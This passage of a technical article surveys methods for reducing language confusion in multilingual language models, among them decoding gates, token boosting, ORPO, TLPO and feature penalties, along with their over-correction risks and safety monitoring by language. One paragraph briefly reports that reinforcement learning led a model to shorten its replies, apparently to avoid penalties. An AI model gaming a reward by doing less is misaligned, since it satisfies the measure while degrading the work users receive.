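The gate is a small two-layer network that runs alongside the language model. At each step it reads the model's final internal vector and predicts which scripts the next token may use. The Qwen team first sorted the vocabulary into four groups: Chinese and Japanese, Latin, symbols and numbers, and all other scripts. They then trained the gate as follows:

1. Run the language model on a text and take its scores for the next token.
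2. Divide each score by the length of that token's vector, which removes the head start of tokens from common languages.
3. Keep only the leading candidates and note which groups they belong to.
4. Train the gate to predict those groups from the internal vector, leaving the language model unchanged.

This is called self-distillation because the labels come from the model's own adjusted scores, so nobody has to annotate the data. The training set had about 78,000 samples in more than 200 languages. A gate trained without the second step left Latin letters in 6.2% of Qwen3-8B's translations, compared with 2.0% for a gate trained with it.

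During ordinary use, the gate blocks a token only if the sampler could actually pick it and its group is not allowed. Three further rules restrict it:

- It never blocks symbols or tokens from the "other scripts" group.
- It always allows the group of the previous token, ignoring symbols.
- It does nothing if none of the model's leading candidates belongs to a group it would allow.

| Model | Latin letters, before | Latin letters, after | Chinese or Japanese, before | Chinese or Japanese, after |
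|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 12.1% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.4% | 2.9% | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 4.4% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The table gives the share of translations with at least one wrong-script character. Translation quality held steady, and accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test changed by at most 0.8 points in any of the four models. In coding tests with reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B solved 84.4% of problems within ten attempts, down from 86.7%, while GPT-OSS improved slightly. The poster for *Language Confusion Gate* reports that the gate adds about 0.4% to the time per token and that Alibaba runs it in Qwen's production system.

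Under these rules, the gate would not have stopped the Ukrainian words in Llama 3.1 8B's Korean reply, because it never blocks Cyrillic or Korean script. It also would not correct a reply that has started in English, since each English token allows the next one. A wrong English word could even follow a legitimate English product name. And because the gate can't tell English from Spanish, it would not block the English word "once" in a Spanish medicine instruction.

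### Boosting the right language

Language-Aware Token Boosting raises the scores of tokens suited to the language the developer specifies, instead of blocking unsuitable ones. It adds a constant α to the score of every token in that language's script, and to numbers and special characters, which multiplies their weight by e^α. Suppose an English token has a probability of 0.6 and two Korean tokens have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. With α = 2, the combined probability of the Korean tokens rises from 40% to about 83%. The boost doesn't change the relative probabilities of Korean tokens, so the first is still three times as probable as the second.

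An adaptive version applies the boost only when the probabilities of the leading Korean token and the leading non-Korean token differ by less than a threshold β. In the example the gap is 0.3, so a β of 0.5 would trigger the boost and a β of 0.2 would not. A non-Korean token with a large enough lead is therefore left alone, whether it is part of an English brand name or a mistake.

*Language-Aware Token Boosting* found that with either version of boosting, Llama 3 8B wrote no Chinese, Thai or Arabic summaries that were mainly in the wrong language. In Korean, the rate was 10.4% with the plain version and 11.5% with the adaptive one, compared with 12.4% for the same model fine-tuned on many languages, so boosting did about as well without any training. The plain version didn't slow the model down, but the adaptive one cut tokens per second by 27%. Boosting didn't improve French results beyond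 what naming the language had achieved, because a check based on script can't distinguish most French tokens from English ones.

In practice, the two methods differ mainly in what determines the output language. Boosting enforces whatever language the system supplies, so if the system picks Korean for an English question that contains a few Korean nouns, the user will get an answer consistently in Korean.

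### Multilingual fine-tuning and preference training

Adding 10% non-English examples to the instruction data almost eliminated whole-line errors in Command R on same-language prompts. Marchisio and colleagues found that preference tuning on multilingual data then raised the line-level pass rate on cross-language prompts from 78.2% to 89.4%. The word-level pass rate fell from 90.0% to 86.9%, so more replies were in the right language, but a larger share of those contained stray English words.

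Lee, Woo and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs*, suggest that ordinary fine-tuning is too weak because it rewards the right text without penalizing mixed text. They used ORPO, a form of preference training that does both. Its loss is

loss = −log P(preferred) − λ × log σ(log [odds(preferred) / odds(rejected)])

where odds(y) = P(y) / (1 − P(y)), P is the model's length-adjusted probability for a reply, σ squeezes its input to between 0 and 1, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The preferred replies were in Korean and the rejected ones had the same content in English. At a high temperature of 1.2, the share of OLMo 2 7B's output sentences that were at least 90% Korean rose from 30.4% to 98.8%.

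Ordinary fine-tuning on the same Korean replies did almost as well without the penalty. Lee and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy on a Korean knowledge test, but in the Qwen team's comparison, ORPO lowered Qwen3-8B's score on the multilingual knowledge test from 61.4% to 57.3% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 46.1% to 43.2%. A developer who tries ORPO should therefore test more than the language being trained.

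One possible reason for the losses is that ORPO penalizes the whole rejected reply, even when only one word is wrong. TLPO, the method of Choo and colleagues at Samsung SDS, trains only on the point where the error occurs. It lets the model write a reply, finds the first token in a wrong language, and takes the 16 most probable tokens at that position. It continues each candidate for three more tokens to see whether the result is in an acceptable language, then assigns a reward R. The training signal for candidate i is

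A(i) = p(i) × (R(i) − μ) / Z

where p is the candidate's probability, μ is the probability-weighted average reward, and Z scales the signals so that their absolute values add up to 1. Take three candidates: a wrong one at 0.5 and two right ones at 0.3 and 0.1. Their signals are −0.5, +0.375 and +0.125. The wrong token loses probability, and the right ones gain in proportion to what they had before.

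The next table averages results for four models and four languages. "Pass rate" is the share of replies with no wrong-language word, and "accuracy" is the average over ten tests, most of them in English.

| Training method | Pass rate, English allowed | Accuracy | Pass rate, English counted as an error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 58.4% | 63.3% | 58.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 99.1% | 50.7% | 47.2% | 50.7% |
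| DPO | 98.3% | 55.9% | 72.7% | 54.6% |
| ORPO | 97.3% | 55.1% | 69.8% | 54.6% |
| TLPO | 99.2% | 58.1% | 77.6% | 56.2% |

TLPO had the best pass rates and kept nearly all of the models' accuracy, at least when English words were allowed. TLPO's developers ran the comparison, and the very large drop for ordinary fine-tuning may be due as much to the examples they used as to the method. Still, the two preference methods lost accuracy on several models in the Qwen team's or Samsung's tests, so the case for smaller, more targeted changes is fairly convincing.

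Choo and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a clean reply and −1 for a confused one. The replies got steadily shorter, and the researchers left the results out. A shorter reply is less likely to contain a word in the wrong language, so the model may have learned to write less. DeepSeek's consistency reward uses the share of words in the right language, so a model gains less from shortening its replies. Oh and colleagues used preference tuning for a different purpose, to teach a model which language to choose for a mixed prompt.

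### Penalizing a language feature

The Chinese feature that grows stronger before an unwanted switch can also serve as a training signal. Deng and colleagues added a penalty on it during fine-tuning:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × penalty

penalty = average over non-Chinese text of Σ max(0, f(s) − α(j))

Here f(s) is the strength of Chinese feature s before the autoencoder sets negative values to zero, α(j) is that feature's usual strength in language j, and λ is the weight of the penalty. If the feature is normally at −1 in Thai text and rises to 3, the penalty is 4. If it falls to −2, there is no penalty. The baseline α(j) has to allow negative values because the feature is often below zero in other languages. The researchers applied the penalty at several layers and left out Chinese text, where the feature should be active.

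*Qwen-Scope* reports results for two Qwen3 models, each trained on 210,000 examples. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, unwanted switching to Chinese fell from 0.81% with ordinary fine-tuning to 0.22% with the sparse-feature penalty. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it fell only from 0.96% to 0.66%. A simpler penalty on the probabilities of Chinese tokens reduced the larger model's rate to 0.70%, so using sparse features added very little in that model. The sparse-feature penalty worked better against switching to Korean, which fell from 0.43% to 0.07% in the larger model and from 0.36% to zero in the smaller one.

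The penalty had mixed effects on other abilities. The larger model scored 2.1 points lower on general knowledge and 2.9 lower on common-sense reasoning, but 2.4 higher on coding. The smaller one scored 0.9 points higher on general knowledge and 2.1 lower on math. These scores come from training runs with 110,000 examples, in which the larger model's switching rate fell from 0.83% to 0.62%. For a developer of that model, a 0.2-point gain in consistency may not justify a possible loss of two or three points elsewhere. The method also needs a sparse autoencoder for the model, which most developers would have to train first.

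### When the correction goes too far

A parent who asks in Arabic about a medicine called Calpol may need to see "Calpol" in Latin letters to match it to the box. A method that suppresses Latin letters could replace the name with an Arabic spelling. It could also paraphrase an English error message that the user needs to search for, or translate a quotation whose exact wording matters. Translation requests are the most obvious problem, because the output should be in a different language from the request.

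The Qwen team tested the gate on English words that human annotators had judged natural in Qwen3-8B's translations, and it allowed 86.7% of them. If a technical answer needs five such words, and each is blocked or allowed independently, the gate has about an even chance of blocking at least one.

The paper also tests a set of sentences for which 38.4% of the human translations contain Latin letters. With the gate, the share of Qwen3-8B's translations containing Latin letters fell from 46.3% to 25.9%. Part of that drop must come from the gate removing errors. The paper calls the new rate "not much lower" than the human one, although it is about a third lower. Claude Sonnet 4 used Latin letters in only 23.3% of its translations, so there may be no single correct rate. Someone who knows both languages would have to check whether the missing words made the translations worse.

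Choo and colleagues found that average accuracy fell by about two points when TLPO treated all English as an error, compared with 0.3 points when it allowed English. They attribute the larger drop to suppressing a language that the models use for much of their knowledge.

The feature penalty can cause the same problem less visibly. If an answer labeled as Thai in the training data quotes a Chinese proverb, the penalty applies to the proverb too. Deng and colleagues measured switching only on questions whose answers should contain no Chinese, so their test could not detect whether a model had become less likely to quote Chinese when it should. A fair test also needs prompts that call for Chinese, with separate scores for unwanted words and missing ones.

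### Records, translations and classifier tests

A reply in the right language can still be dangerous. Choo and colleagues warn that TLPO may preserve toxic patterns from the original model, or even amplify them in the target language, and that developers still need separate safety filtering. The classifiers and reviewers must then filter more text in languages they may handle badly.

As a first step, a company could log the detected language of the user's latest message and of each passage in the reply for each conversation, along with any language the user or operator asked for. Without the user's language, the company can't tell an error from an ordinary change of language. Short passages also need a check of which script they use, because language detectors are unreliable on them.

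Such a log will contain many false alarms. Suppose 0.5% of replies contain a passage in the wrong language, and the detector catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the other replies. In 100,000 replies, it would flag 450 replies with real errors and 995 without. The overall flag rate is still useful, because a jump from 1.4% to 3% after an update would be hard to miss.

For reasoning models, the log should include the language of the reasoning trace, but a business using another company's model may be unable to record it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for model behavior, explains that users and developers don't see the hidden reasoning, except possibly as a summary. In that case, only OpenAI could log the language of the reasoning.

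The second measure is to translate a copy of the reply for reviewers and keep the original beside it. The company can also run a classifier on both versions and flag the reply if either looks harmful. If the classifier misses 35% of harmful texts in the original language and 20% in translation, and the errors are independent, checking both versions misses only 7%. But the errors will overlap, because the classifier can miss the same euphemism in both versions. Checking both also raises more false alarms. Two independent false alarm rates of 5% combine to almost 10%.

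The third is to test classifiers on the languages the model actually produces. As in the earlier worked example, the overall miss rate depends on each language's share of the harmful replies and on the classifier's miss rate in that language. Developers can roughly estimate the shares from the log, though harmful replies may be distributed differently from the rest. Measuring the miss rates takes more work, because estimating a miss rate of 35% to within five percentage points requires about 350 harmful replies in that language, labeled by people who read it. Replies in mixed languages and in romanized Hindi or Arabic should count as separate categories. The developer should repeat the estimate after switching on a gate or retraining the model, because either can change the shares.

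These three measures have less direct support than the decoding and training methods, all of which researchers have tested on real models. Classifiers are the best tested of the three, since several studies report their errors by language, though mostly for prompts. The evidence for logging comes from tests of language detectors. The evidence for translated copies comes from X-Guard, which translates text before classifying it, and from experiments in which people judged translations without a trained reviewer's tools.

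### What developers have said about reply language

Of the two companies considered here, Anthropic has the more specific rules. Its 2026 constitution for Claude discusses a case where the operator wants English but the user writes in French, and its documentation advises operators to specify the reply language.

OpenAI's general order of authority would apply to the same dispute. A developer's instruction outranks a user's, and a later message outranks an earlier one from the same source. A developer's clear rule to answer only in English would therefore override a user's request for French. But the model should also consider the intent behind an instruction, so a rule written only to keep the tone formal might allow formal French. When a user's intent is unclear, as with a photo sent without comment, OpenAI recommends that the model make a safe guess and state its assumptions, or ask a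 question where appropriate. OpenAI adds that its released models don't yet fully follow these rules.

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes how the company adapts ChatGPT for particular countries, including a pilot for students in Estonia. Localization may change the language or tone, but OpenAI promises that it "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". The company also promises ChatGPT users "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information".

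Both promises suggest testing more than the reply's language. A developer could ask the same medical question in English and Arabic and have bilingual doctors compare the warnings. If the English answer tells the parent when to take a feverish child to a doctor and the Arabic one doesn't, the substance has changed, even if both are in the right language. A system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, would be a good place to publish the results, next to the classifier's miss rate for each output language.
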